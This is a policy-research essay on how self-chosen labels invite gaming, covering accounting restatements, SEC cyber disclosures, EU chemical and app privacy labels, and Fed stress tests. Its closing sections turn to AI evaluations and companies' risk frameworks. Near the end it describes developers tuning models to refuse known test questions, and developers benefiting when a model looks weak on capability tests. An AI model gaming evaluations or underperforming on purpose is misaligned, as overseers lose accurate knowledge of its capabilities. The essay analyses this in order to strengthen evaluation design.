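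How much an AI label lowers people's opinion of content depends on what they are judging. A representative survey of British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), again found lower perceived accuracy but few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether readers believed the author was an AI model or a human expert, or were told nothing. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports, from a review of earlier work, that people are more critical of high-stakes content, such as news, than of marketing. The same neutral word could therefore harm a newspaper but not an advertiser.

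### How labels affect the people who disclose

Creators may respond to a label before any viewer sees it. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes two experiments in which people made images with an AI tool. When they expected viewers to learn about the AI, most of them left the creative work to the tool, because they feared that viewers wouldn't recognize their contribution anyway. Like the bakers who added sesame, they had less reason to limit what the label described once they expected it to apply.

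These experiments compared disclosure with no disclosure and did not test milder wording against harsher wording. The researchers also decided whether viewers would be told, so creators had no chance to hide their use of AI. The studies of wording measured only what audiences thought. None of this research shows whether a milder label leads more creators to declare AI use.

Audience reactions are a poor substitute for that evidence, because people deciding whether to disclose may misjudge their audience. Banks paid extra to avoid the discount window even though Beyhaghi and Gerlach could find no sign that investors or examiners punished borrowers. Creators could likewise overestimate or underestimate how viewers will react. A platform could test the effect of wording by showing randomly chosen creators different words on the form where they declare AI use, keeping the rules and penalties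 the same for everyone, and then checking a sample of the undeclared posts.

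## How often firms choose the milder label when they classify themselves

A firm that picks its own label can disclose an event fully and still avoid a harsh label by choosing a milder one. Such reclassification gaming is hard to count because someone has to decide which label was right, and the firm usually knows the facts best. The best data come from American accounting, where companies publish the size of the errors they correct, so researchers can compare that size with the label.

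### Restatements and revisions

When a US-listed company finds an error in its past accounts, it must decide whether the error was material, meaning it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A material error requires a "restatement", in which the company files a public notice that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts, and its auditor revises the opinion on them. If the company judges the error immaterial, it can make a "revision", which corrects the old figures in its next regular report, typically in a footnote.

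Investors get the corrected numbers under either label. The milder label lets the company avoid the notice and the new audit opinion, and it could also save executives money. Many companies have clawback provisions, which let them take back executives' bonuses that were based on wrong figures. For years these provisions generally applied to restatements but not to revisions.

The company's auditor checks the choice of label first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, can also ask for the reasoning behind it. Neither has a fixed threshold. According to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*, a common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of earnings. It also reports that the number of restatements had fallen by more than 80% since 2005. Dunshee (2020), in *Clawbacks*, reviewed the evidence and found that about 70% of corrections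 were by then revisions.

Better accounting could explain much of that decline. But in March 2022 the SEC's acting chief accountant said some companies' analyses "appear to be biased" toward finding an error immaterial (*Restatements*, 2022).

### Checking the label against the error

Accounting researcher Rachel Thompson tested this suspicion in her doctoral dissertation, *Revisions Versus Restatements* (2017). She examined 2,476 corrections that companies filed between August 2004 and December 2015, about half under each label. She counted an error as material if it met at least one of several tests. Some concerned its size, such as whether it exceeded 5% of income, and others its nature, such as whether it had turned a loss into a profit, let the company meet analysts' forecasts, broken the terms of a loan or involved misconduct.

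Thirty-eight percent of the revisions met at least one test, compared with 85% of the restatements. The approximate counts are below.

| Company's label | Errors that met a test | Errors that met no test |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 1,053 | 186 |
| Revision | 470 | 767 |

By this measure, companies gave the milder label to about 31% of the errors that deserved the harsher one. They also gave the harsher label to about 20% of the errors that seemed to deserve the milder one. Companies have little apparent reason to exaggerate their own mistakes, so the second figure probably reflects caution or facts that the tests missed. If the tests miss some material errors, they may also flag some immaterial ones.

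The 38% figure depends heavily on a test Thompson added to the SEC's own list of criteria, which is whether a revision affected a core account, such as a main source of revenue or a key expense. About 24% of revisions did. Only 6% changed annual income by more than both 5% of pre-tax income and 1% of revenue. A careful accountant could therefore have called some of the errors in the 38% immaterial.

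Later versions of the study give other figures. Thompson's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?*, puts the share at 45%, a figure that newspapers repeated. The abstract of the working paper, Thompson's *Reporting Misstatements as Revisions* (2019), gives "approximately one third". The journal version, Thompson's *Reporting misstatements as revisions* (2023), gives 29%. The 38% and 45% figures cover the same years, so the gap between them must come from how Thompson selected and tested the errors, not from companies' behavior. The figure to use is 29%, from the final version, which also calls these revisions "suspect" instead of "material".

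### Do executives relabel errors to keep their pay?

A suspect revision could be an honest judgment, so Thompson looked for gaming by checking whether suspect revisions were more common at firms where executives stood to lose pay from a restatement.

In the 2019 summary, companies with clawback provisions labeled 70.1% of their material errors as revisions, compared with 26.8% at companies without them. This gap probably overstates the effect of the clawback, since companies that adopt such provisions may differ in other ways and may make less serious errors. The 2023 version reports a much smaller effect, with suspect revisions 15% to 29% more likely under the threat of a clawback. If that is a relative increase, companies that would have made 100 suspect revisions without the threat made 115 to 129 with it, so most would have happened anyway, whether from honest judgment or for some other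 self-interested reason.

The details fit gaming better than honest judgment. The effect was strongest where the company could reclaim pay without proving misconduct and where the correction substantially lowered past income. According to the 2019 summary, it was also stronger when an error met fewer of the tests, which left more room for argument, and when more of the chief executive's pay depended on performance. We would expect this pattern if executives were worried about their bonuses, but there is no obvious reason to expect it if companies simply knew more about their errors than Thompson did.

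An earlier study, published by Tan and Young in 2015, reached a more favorable conclusion. According to Thompson, it found that companies making revisions were more profitable and better governed than those making restatements, which Tan and Young took as a sign of good faith. Both findings can be true. If most revisions are honest, the companies making them will look sound on average even if some executives are protecting their pay.

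The evidence is stronger that executives were avoiding the loss of pay, a duty attached to the label, than that they were avoiding the stigma of the word "restatement". The 2017 version found that share prices fell further after restatements than after revisions of similarly severe errors, but the 2019 version found no significant difference after accounting for the materiality tests. Investors took some time to react to suspect revisions, since the difference from other revisions appeared over a month but not over three days.

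### How much the checkers catch

Auditors limit relabeling to some extent. Thompson (2017) found that companies were less likely to use their discretion to avoid a restatement if their auditor was an expert in their industry, though hiring one of the four largest audit firms made no difference. *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (2012) examined a more extreme choice by managers, leaving a known material error uncorrected. Auditors were less likely to allow this as their fees rose, although higher fees might have been expected to make them more lenient. The study attributes this result to auditors' concern for their reputations.

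The PCAOB (2025), the US audit regulator, reports that restatements occurred at a rate of about 3% a year between 2005 and 2024. Just under 30% of them followed a change of auditor in the previous year, although only 11% of companies change auditors in a typical year. A new auditor may be more willing to insist on the harsher label because it never approved the old accounts, but troubled companies may also change auditors more often.

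The SEC does not always object when a company picks the milder label. Dunshee describes a case in which SEC staff accepted a revision even though the error had turned a quarterly loss per share into a profit.

All of these figures leave out companies that corrected nothing. In *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019) studied companies that appeared to have backdated stock options, or falsely claimed to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Nearly nine in ten of those whose backdating looked material never restated their accounts, so silence was far more common than the harsh label. Regulators may encourage this silence when they penalize companies for reporting themselves.

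A rule the SEC adopted in October 2022 has since removed much of the incentive to choose the milder label. It requires listed companies to have clawback policies that cover revisions as well as restatements, so executives can no longer protect a bonus by calling a correction a revision. They may still benefit from persuading the auditor that past accounts need no correction. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counted 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 the year before, but because the count combines all kinds of restatement, it can't show whether companies now choose between the labels more honestly.

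### Two headings for a cyberattack

Since December 18, 2023, US listed companies have had to report material cyberattacks under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents". They must do so within four business days of deciding that the attack was material, not of discovering it. They can voluntarily report any other attack under "Other Events", which covers all sorts of news.

A company that reports an attack under the milder heading, "Other Events", avoids some duties as well as the word "material". The report has no deadline or required contents, while a report under the harsher heading must describe the attack and its likely effects on the business. The company must still decide, without unreasonable delay, whether the attack was material.

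At first, many companies chose the harsher heading when they didn't have to. In early 2024, several used it for attacks they said had caused no material harm. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) suggests they were afraid the SEC would second-guess them if they chose the milder one. This behavior is close to precautionary classification and is the opposite of gaming the labels.

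On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of company filings, issued a statement that CLS Blue Sky Blog reprinted. He encouraged companies to use a milder heading, such as "Other Events", for attacks that they considered immaterial or had not yet assessed. He argued that if companies reported every attack under the harsher heading, investors could mistake minor attacks for serious ones, or serious ones for minor ones. He also said that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports.

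SEC staff followed this up with letters. *Lessons Learned* (2025), by Debevoise, a law firm that tracks these filings, counts 14 letters between May 24 and July 26, 2024, all about reports under the harsher heading. One went to AT&T. After hackers stole phone and text-message records for nearly all of its customers, the company reported a material incident but said it did not yet know whether its finances would suffer. The staff asked why AT&T had used that heading, and later rejected its view that an attack could be material without any material effects to disclose.

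"Material" here refers to what matters to investors, so a company can in good faith give a very harmful attack the milder label if most of the harm falls on other people. Many people would call the theft of almost every AT&T customer's phone records serious, regardless of its effect on the company's profits.

### Did companies report less, or only elsewhere?

Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that had reported a new attack since April 2024, 26 under "Other Events" and 15 under the harsher heading. The count starts several weeks before Gerding's statement, so it combines reports from before and after the statement, which Debevoise's count separates.

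| Period | "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" | "Other Events" | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2023 to the statement | 17 | 6 (from January) | 4.5 |
| After the statement, to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 | 5.0 |

Three companies in the second period reported first under the milder heading and later under the harsher one. If each is counted once, the total is about 4.6 a month, almost the same as before. Companies seem to have moved their reports from one heading to the other without reporting fewer attacks. But with so few reports, a modest change in companies' willingness to disclose would be hard to detect, and nobody knows how many attacks there were.

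The harsher heading, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", also became more informative after the May 2024 statement. Debevoise found that two of the 17 companies that used it before the statement identified a material impact in their first report, compared with five of nine afterward. Before the statement, an investor who saw the heading was usually reading about an attack with no known material impact.

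The harsher heading has remained uncommon. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a list from the data vendor edgar.tools, names 48 companies that had used it by June 15, 2026. Its entries match Debevoise's figures for 2024, then show about 14 companies in 2025 and eight or nine in the first half of 2026. That is a little over one a month, down from more than three before the statement. Companies still use the heading for serious cases. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, Amgen judged an attack material in July 2026 because the stolen files included patients' health information and proprietary data.

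Use of the milder heading is harder to track after 2024. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that by May 2026 Debevoise's tracker had reached 50 companies under "Other Events" and 29 under the harsher heading, with five under both. The 29 can't be a full count, because Debevoise had already found 26 by the end of 2024 and the vendor's list includes far more than three since then. The 50 may be incomplete too, so it isn't safe to conclude from it that total reporting has fallen.

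Only a few companies that first disclosed an attack under "Other Events" later declared it material, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Most of these attacks may have been minor, or companies may have used the milder heading to look open while avoiding the harsher judgment. Filings under the milder heading are shorter and leave out many of the facts an outsider would need to tell which explanation is right.

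Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) observes that companies filed far fewer reports than the rise in cyberattacks would suggest. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, are more positive about the rule, which they think has worked in combination with strong enforcement. But by May 2026 the SEC had not punished anyone for a late or inadequate report under the new cyber heading, so enforcement of the rule itself can't explain much of its success. Strauss and colleagues also want a similar heading for AI incidents. They found that about two-thirds of more than 7,800 company filings about AI were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. However, a "material AI incident" heading would leave companies with the same choice of label, and harm to the public would count only as far as it mattered to investors.

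### When companies disagree about the same chemical

In the European Union, the company that makes or imports a hazardous chemical usually classifies it, although regulators set binding classifications for several thousand substances. The classification determines the warnings on the label, including whether it reads "Danger" or the milder "Warning". It can also bring duties under other laws, such as those on protecting workers. A milder classification can therefore spare a company stigma and save it money.

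Companies send their classifications to the European Chemicals Agency, which publishes them in an inventory without first checking their accuracy. By the first deadline, in January 2011, the agency had received about 3.1 million notifications for some 107,000 substances, an average of 29 each. The inventory often shows different hazard classes for what is nominally the same substance, so readers can spot a company with an unusually mild label. Accounting data don't allow this comparison because no two companies make the same error.

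An unusually mild label may still be correct. One company's version of a chemical may contain a toxic impurity that another's does not, or the two may be sold in different physical forms. EU law also generally lets companies classify health hazards from existing information, without new tests, so a company with few studies can honestly arrive at a milder class than one with many. A company that leaves out a hazard class has to indicate whether the data were missing, inconclusive or good enough to rule it out, but someone who sees only the label can't tell which of these applies.

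The law already required companies to make every effort to agree on one classification, but they could keep disagreeing without explaining why. Since a 2024 revision, a company must give its reasons if it departs from the most severe classification in the inventory or introduces one more severe than the others. A company can still choose a mild label, but its stated reason gives an inspector a specific claim to check, such as the absence of an impurity.

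### What apps declare and what they send

Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for new and updated apps since December 2020. The label lists the kinds of data an app collects and whether the developer uses that data to track people. The mildest label is "Data Not Collected". Developers write the labels themselves, and Apple introduced them with a note that it had not verified the information. A developer who posts a false label may attract customers who care about privacy, and faces no consequences unless someone notices.

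Outsiders can check these labels by recording what an app sends over the internet. Koch, Wessels and colleagues did this for 1,687 apps from the German App Store in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). They planted identifiable data on the phones, opened each app without touching anything in it, and looked for those data in the traffic. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, since many apps send more data once people start using them.

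A similar test cast doubt on the mildest label, which declares that an app collects no data. In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) studied 1,759 apps from Apple's UK store, just over a fifth of which carried this label. More than two-thirds of the apps with the label contacted a known tracking company's server the first time they ran. Not every such contact breaks the rules, because Apple doesn't count data as "collected" if the recipient keeps them only long enough to answer a request. Still, customers can learn very little from a label that is doubtful this often.

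Many of the false labels may be mistakes. Developers use other companies' code in their apps, for example to show advertisements or record crashes, and may not know what data that code sends. Li, Reiman and colleagues watched and interviewed 12 developers as they filled in labels for their own apps, in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022). The developers misunderstood Apple's definitions, and some declared data they did not need to.

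### Telling error, judgment and gaming apart

Honest errors should go in both directions. Some app developers declared too much, some companies restated errors that met no test of materiality, and many American chemical plants overstated their danger zones. If all the mistakes in a set of labels favored the firms, carelessness would be a poor explanation. But mistakes in both directions do not rule out gaming, because a minority of firms could be gaming their labels while others make honest mistakes.

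Defensible judgments should cluster near the threshold, where competent people disagree, so the size of Thompson's suspect errors matters. A firm could reasonably choose either label for a 4% error that affects a core account, but not for a 30% error. But closeness to the threshold doesn't show that a firm chose its label in good faith, because one that wants to game its label will also prefer borderline cases, which are the easiest to defend.

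Thompson's comparison of companies with and without clawbacks avoids this problem. The size of an executive's possible loss has no bearing on whether an error is material, so if the label changes with the loss, something other than the facts is affecting it. This method can estimate how much gaming occurs in a large group of firms, but it can't identify which firms are doing it.

Identifying a firm that understated an incident usually takes evidence of what it knew when it chose its words. In January 2021 Flagstar, a bank, reported a cyberattack under "Other Events" and said it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information". According to the SEC, it had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account balances. Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings.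 The SEC's case concerned how Flagstar described the attack rather than which label it chose, because the harsher heading did not exist in 2021.

Debevoise notes that the SEC also faulted Flagstar's procedures for not setting out how to judge materiality, who should do it or how to record the decision. Without such a record, an investigator may be unable to tell a bad judgment from a dishonest one. An investigator would have the same problem with an AI developer that assessed its own systems, as the EU AI Act often allows, and kept only the final label.

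## What publishing bank stress-test results did to banks' behavior

The Federal Reserve labels the largest American banks, whereas a company that corrects its accounts or reports a cyberattack picks its own label, at least at first. The Fed publishes an estimate of how each bank would fare in a severe recession, and for several years it could also announce that a bank had, in effect, failed. A public failing grade might make a bank safer or only better at passing the test. The Fed has changed how it expresses a bad result twice since 2009, but the duties that come with a bad result have also changed.

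### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Losses use up capital first, so a bank with plenty of capital can lose a lot of money and still repay depositors. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, described the test in a 2016 speech, *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing*. Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans, securities and trading positions. The Fed invents a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. It uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and revenue over nine quarters, and publishes the capital that would remain. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 13% to 8% in the scenario, it is still above the legal minimum of 4.5%.

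Nobody can measure a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession the way a laboratory measures the sugar in a cereal, so a stress-test result depends heavily on the scenario and the models. A bank can improve its result by becoming safer or by exploiting gaps in the models.

### A shortfall in dollars

By the fall of 2008, investors doubted the big banks, which could not credibly say how much they might lose on mortgages. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury during the crisis and recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that investors assumed the worst. Sound banks could not prove they were sound, so the government tested 19 institutions and published each one's results on May 7, 2009.

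Regulators told each weak bank how much capital to raise within six months, rather than giving it a failing grade. The amount was enough to keep the bank above the minimum if the scenario came true. Ten banks had shortfalls totaling $75 billion. Nine raised the money privately by the deadline. The tenth, Ally Financial, used government capital, according to Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015) in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. Bank shares recovered, and the ten banks and several others without a shortfall raised $100 billion in common equity.

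The wording may have helped, since a bank with a shortfall could see from the dollar figure exactly how much capital it needed. But the Treasury had promised capital to qualifying banks that couldn't raise it privately, and taxpayers had already put almost $190 billion into 18 of the 19 banks tested. Investors could buy shares in a bank with a published shortfall knowing that it had government backing.

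### When the Fed could object

In 2011 the Fed began an annual review of big banks' plans for dividends and share buybacks. It could object to a plan on quantitative or qualitative grounds. A quantitative objection meant that the planned payments would leave the bank's capital below the minimum in the stress-test scenario. A qualitative objection meant that the Fed did not trust how the bank managed risk, for example because its data or internal controls were poor. After either kind of objection, the bank needed the Fed's permission to pay its shareholders anything. The Fed usually let a bank with a qualitative objection pay as much as the year before, but no more.

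In 2011 the Fed did not name the banks whose plans it had rejected, although some of them disclosed the rejection themselves. It began publishing each bank's test results in 2012, and in 2013 it also began naming the banks it had rejected and briefly giving its reasons. The financial press covered the announcements extensively.

Some banks responded by working on how to pass the tests. When the Fed reviewed the program after 2015, officials from the smaller banks described pressure to spend money on appearing as sophisticated as the largest banks, by building complex models and writing extensive documentation. Tarullo reported that they wanted to avoid a possible public objection, even though the Fed had never intended to hold them to that standard. They may have feared the limit on payouts as much as the publicity, and because they were also asking for lighter rules, they may have overstated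 the burden.

The same review also pushed banks to fix real weaknesses. In 2009 many large banks could not assemble the data to measure their exposures. By 2016 some, particularly the simpler ones, met or nearly met the Fed's expectations.

Banks could avoid a quantitative objection more easily once the Fed began letting them reduce their planned payouts after seeing their test results. A bank on course to fail could then pass by paying out less, which left it with more capital to absorb losses but did not make its loans any safer.

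### From objection to buffer

The Fed phased out qualitative objections. In 2016 it proposed exempting banks with less than $250 billion in assets and little international or nonbank business. In 2020 it dropped the objections altogether and moved the assessment of management into its ordinary examinations, whose findings are normally confidential.

The 2020 reform also replaced the pass-or-fail result with a "stress capital buffer" that each bank must hold above the minimum capital requirement. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the scenario plus a year of planned dividends, and is at least 2.5%. Tarullo had illustrated the idea with a bank whose ratio falls from 13% to 8%. Leaving dividends aside, its buffer is 5%. If it also faces a 3% surcharge because its failure would endanger other firms, it needs 12.5% in total (the 4.5% minimum + 3% + 5%). Below that level,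 limits on dividends, buybacks and executive bonuses apply automatically and tighten as capital falls further.

A weak result therefore still restricts payouts, but the Fed now publishes a higher percentage for the bank's required capital instead of announcing that it objects. Investors can still look up each bank's projected losses. This seems close to what people who favor neutral names propose, which is a milder word with much the same duties.

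But banks' duties did change. The old test assumed that a bank would make all its planned dividends and buybacks throughout the scenario, while the buffer counts only one year of dividends. When Tarullo first set out the plan, the Fed expected it to raise requirements for the eight largest banks and lower them for the rest. The change also came in 2020, the year of the pandemic, so simply comparing banks before and after that year cannot isolate the effect of the milder rebuke.

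In June 2020, the Fed planned to withhold individual banks' results from an extra analysis of the pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti (2020) replied in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure was "the main point" of a stress test and that hiding the results would damage the test's credibility. They objected to secrecy, whereas the buffer softened the wording of a bad result without hiding each bank's numbers.

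### Did banks become safer?

Large banks' capital ratios rose from roughly 5% around the financial crisis to 12% or more. The tested banks' common equity grew by over $1 trillion after 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The tests probably contributed, since they limited payouts at banks that would have run short of capital under stress.

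But regulators also introduced a new minimum for common equity, a fixed buffer on top of it, and a surcharge for the most important banks. The comparison also starts during a crisis, when capital was unusually low. The increase in capital is good evidence that the rules worked as a whole, but we can learn little from it about the effect of public grades.

Uncertainty about the results may also have made banks more cautious. Banks complained that they held more capital and planned smaller payouts because they could not predict the Fed's results. Unclear thresholds under California's Proposition 65 had a similar effect on some companies. Shareholders may call the banks' extra caution wasteful, but depositors and taxpayers benefit from it.

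Flannery and colleagues studied the effect of publication more directly, using nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Fed released results. They measured the size of share-price movements regardless of direction, because good news for one bank can cancel out bad news for another in an average. Prices moved more than usual around most of these dates, and the movements were larger for riskier banks and those with more debt. The results evidently gave investors new information, without which publication could not have helped them discipline banks.

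The study also found no significant shift in banks' lending toward the types of loan that the Fed's models treated most leniently. However, its data showed only broad loan categories, so it would have missed a bank that replaced safe business loans with riskier ones. The economy was also fairly calm after 2009, and few banks failed the tests. The finding makes a large, obvious distortion unlikely, but banks may still have gamed the tests in subtler ways.

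### Tuning the books to the test

The economists Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra describe the arguments for and against publishing individual banks' results. As Chicago Booth Review (2014) summarizes, publication lets investors make informed decisions about a bank, and their reactions discourage it from taking excessive risks. However, a bank that cares about its published result may choose assets that look good in the test but serve its shareholders badly in the long run. It may make its balance sheet look better shortly before the test, and it may be less frank with regulators if it expects them to publish what they learn.

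Goldstein and Sapra therefore wanted the Fed to keep its models secret so that banks could not "study to the test". They also wanted it to publish each bank's exposures by asset type, country and maturity, so that investors could judge whether the bank had cheated.

Barr gives an example of the gaming they feared. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the Fed's scenario. The hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. Replacing the hedges as they expired would have become prohibitively expensive in a real downturn.

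Suppose the bank with the 5% buffer has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and buys a hedge that would pay $10 billion in the stress-test scenario. Its lowest projected capital ratio rises from 8% to 9%, its buffer falls to 4%, and it can pay out $10 billion that it previously had to keep. If it pays out that money and a recession builds so slowly that the hedge expires before the worst losses, the bank will have neither the hedge nor the $10 billion to absorb them.

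Barr said supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges, but he did not name the banks and was arguing against giving banks more information. The hedges are still a concrete case of banks improving their results without becoming much safer. The Fed had not published its full models at the time, but banks could use the hedges because they knew roughly what kind of recession to expect.

Tarullo explained in 2016 that the Fed kept the computer code secret because a bank that adjusts its assets to suit a model of losses may only have found risks the model misses. By contrast, a factory that meets a pollution limit set using a model has done what the regulator wanted. Chile's sugar threshold worked more like the pollution limit, since cereal makers had to remove sugar to get below it.

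### When banks published their own tests

From 2015 to 2017, banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets had to run their own stress tests, using a scenario from the Fed, and publish some of the results. Smaller banks were exempt. *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness* (Heitz and Wheeler, 2021) uses the smaller banks as a comparison group. It measures how outside scrutiny changed at the banks that published and subtracts the change at those that didn't, which removes trends that affected both groups equally.

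The number of stock analysts covering a bank that published its stress-test results fell by about 0.8 on average, or roughly 5%. Nearly all of the drop was among experienced analysts. The remaining analysts' forecasts became more alike and contained less information specific to the bank, though they were about as accurate as before. The banks' share prices also moved more closely with the overall stock market, a sign that they reflected less news about each bank.

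Heitz and Wheeler think the published tests discouraged analysts from doing their own research. The data did not fit another possible explanation, that the tests simply made the same information easier for everyone to get. In that case, a bank's sensitivity to the market should have shifted once, when investors learned how risky its assets were, and then stayed constant. Comparing banks with similar capital, loan quality and market value also gave results consistent with the main ones.

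The study measured what outsiders did, so it cannot show whether the banks took more or less risk. Its results also differ from those of Flannery and colleagues, who found no drop in the number of analysts or their accuracy at the larger banks that the Fed tested itself. Both studies could be right, because they covered banks of different sizes and tests run by different parties. Heitz and Wheeler warn that regulators also learn from share prices, so publishing more test results could leave a regulator knowing less.

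### The dispute over publishing the models

In December 2024, bank trade groups sued the Fed to make it publish its stress-test models and scenarios and take public comments on them. The Fed announced the same month that it would make similar changes. It issued a proposal in October 2025 and published the full text in the Federal Register in November. Under the proposal, the Fed would publish complete documentation of its models every year and invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models.

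Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued in the Federal Reserve's (2025) announcement that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". She complained that results varied unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports. According to the proposal, banks could plan more easily if they could see how much capital each line of business required. These arguments are serious because test results restrict what a bank can do with its money and a secret model can be wrong.

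Barr, who cast the only vote against the proposal, predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated. He also predicted more use of temporary hedges and cosmetic changes to balance sheets. He expected banks to object in the yearly comments where the models were too harsh, but not where they were too lenient. He warned that the whole system could become more fragile if many banks bought the same favored assets, and that the Fed could not take the models back once it had published them.

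The proposal also changed the models. Barr calculated that the new versions of three models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a fourth model, for revenue, to offset most of this increase and expected no material change in overall capital requirements. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on estimates from the banks.

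According to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), the risk managers' association, replied that examiners can guard against gaming by watching how banks' portfolios change. Supervisors dealt with the macro hedges this way, but only after the hedges had lowered some banks' projected losses.

Barr preferred to stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Fed would raise the ordinary requirements to compensate, keep its models secret and still publish each bank's results. A bad result would bring publicity but no automatic limit on payouts, so banks would have less to gain from gaming the test. Their avoidance of the discount window suggests they would still have a reason to look strong. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called the idea "poor policy" and inconsistent with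 the law, according to Banking Dive.

### The outcome in 2026

In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. Barr dissented because the frozen buffers would not reflect the banks' current risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since the 2020 reform. The smaller fall does not necessarily mean the banks had become safer. Barr had described the proposed scenario as relatively mild, and *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the final version was substantially similar.

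The Fed adopted the final rules on September 29 by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) describes them as largely unchanged from the 2025 proposals. From 2028, a bank's buffer will be based on the average of its last two results. If a bank's projected losses rise from 3% to 5%, its buffer will at first reflect losses of 4%, which halves the immediate effect of a bad result. The Fed expects year-to-year swings in capital requirements to shrink by about half.

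Stress tests could become harder to game because banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. A hedge designed for only one shock will therefore be less useful.

It is too early to tell whether Barr's prediction was right. The effect of publication will also be hard to measure, because other capital rules may change at about the same time. Barr (2026) argues in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* that the March proposals, combined with the stress-test changes, would reduce required common equity. If banks hold less capital in 2029, gaming will be only one of several possible reasons.

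### What carries over to published AI evaluations

AI developers can also tune a product to a test. A developer that knows which questions an evaluation uses to test for dangerous knowledge can train its model to refuse those questions, while the model still answers reworded versions. The refusals would work like the macro hedges, which protected banks mainly in the Fed's own scenario. This is a reason to publish the results of AI evaluations but keep the exact questions secret.

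Keeping a test secret is easier to justify when someone independent runs it. The Fed used its own models on data that banks had to provide, and a separate group of its experts checked those models. If a developer tests its own AI model and keeps the questions secret, outsiders can't tell whether the test was hard or easy. Such evaluations are closer to the tests that Heitz and Wheeler studied. Heitz and Wheeler's results suggest that published scores might discourage outsiders from investigating, although nobody has shown this for AI.

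Unlike a bank, which wants to look strong in a stress test, a developer that wants to avoid a capability label benefits if its model looks weak. A weak test can therefore help the developer, but a bank can't get a better result by putting little effort into a Fed-run test, because the Fed makes the estimate.

Banks and AI developers differ most in how they can respond to a bad result. A bank can raise capital or pay out less, and the extra capital will absorb losses from almost any cause, including ones the scenario left out. A flawed stress test can therefore still make a bank safer. AI safeguards are usually more specific. Monitoring that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks may do nothing to stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon, so if an evaluation misses a danger, the developer's response may miss it too.

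## How AI companies have used their own risk labels

An AI company with its own safety policy names the risk labels, sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy afterward. It can therefore choose how it is tested and decide what happens if it does badly, which a bank can't do in a stress test.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do about a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the company's leaders appoint the group's members and can make decisions without it, although the board can reverse those decisions. No outsider has to agree before a label applies. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their policies and explained changes to them, so anyone can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

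### From "risk" to "capability"

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) listed "Tracked Risk Categories", such as cybersecurity and persuasion, and scored a model's risk in each as low, medium, high or critical. Each category got one score before safeguards and another after them. The April 2025 version replaces these risk scores with two levels of "capability", High and Critical, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately.

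| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the label describes | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability, whatever the safeguards |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model |
| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is high or lower | At Critical, OpenAI must first specify safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
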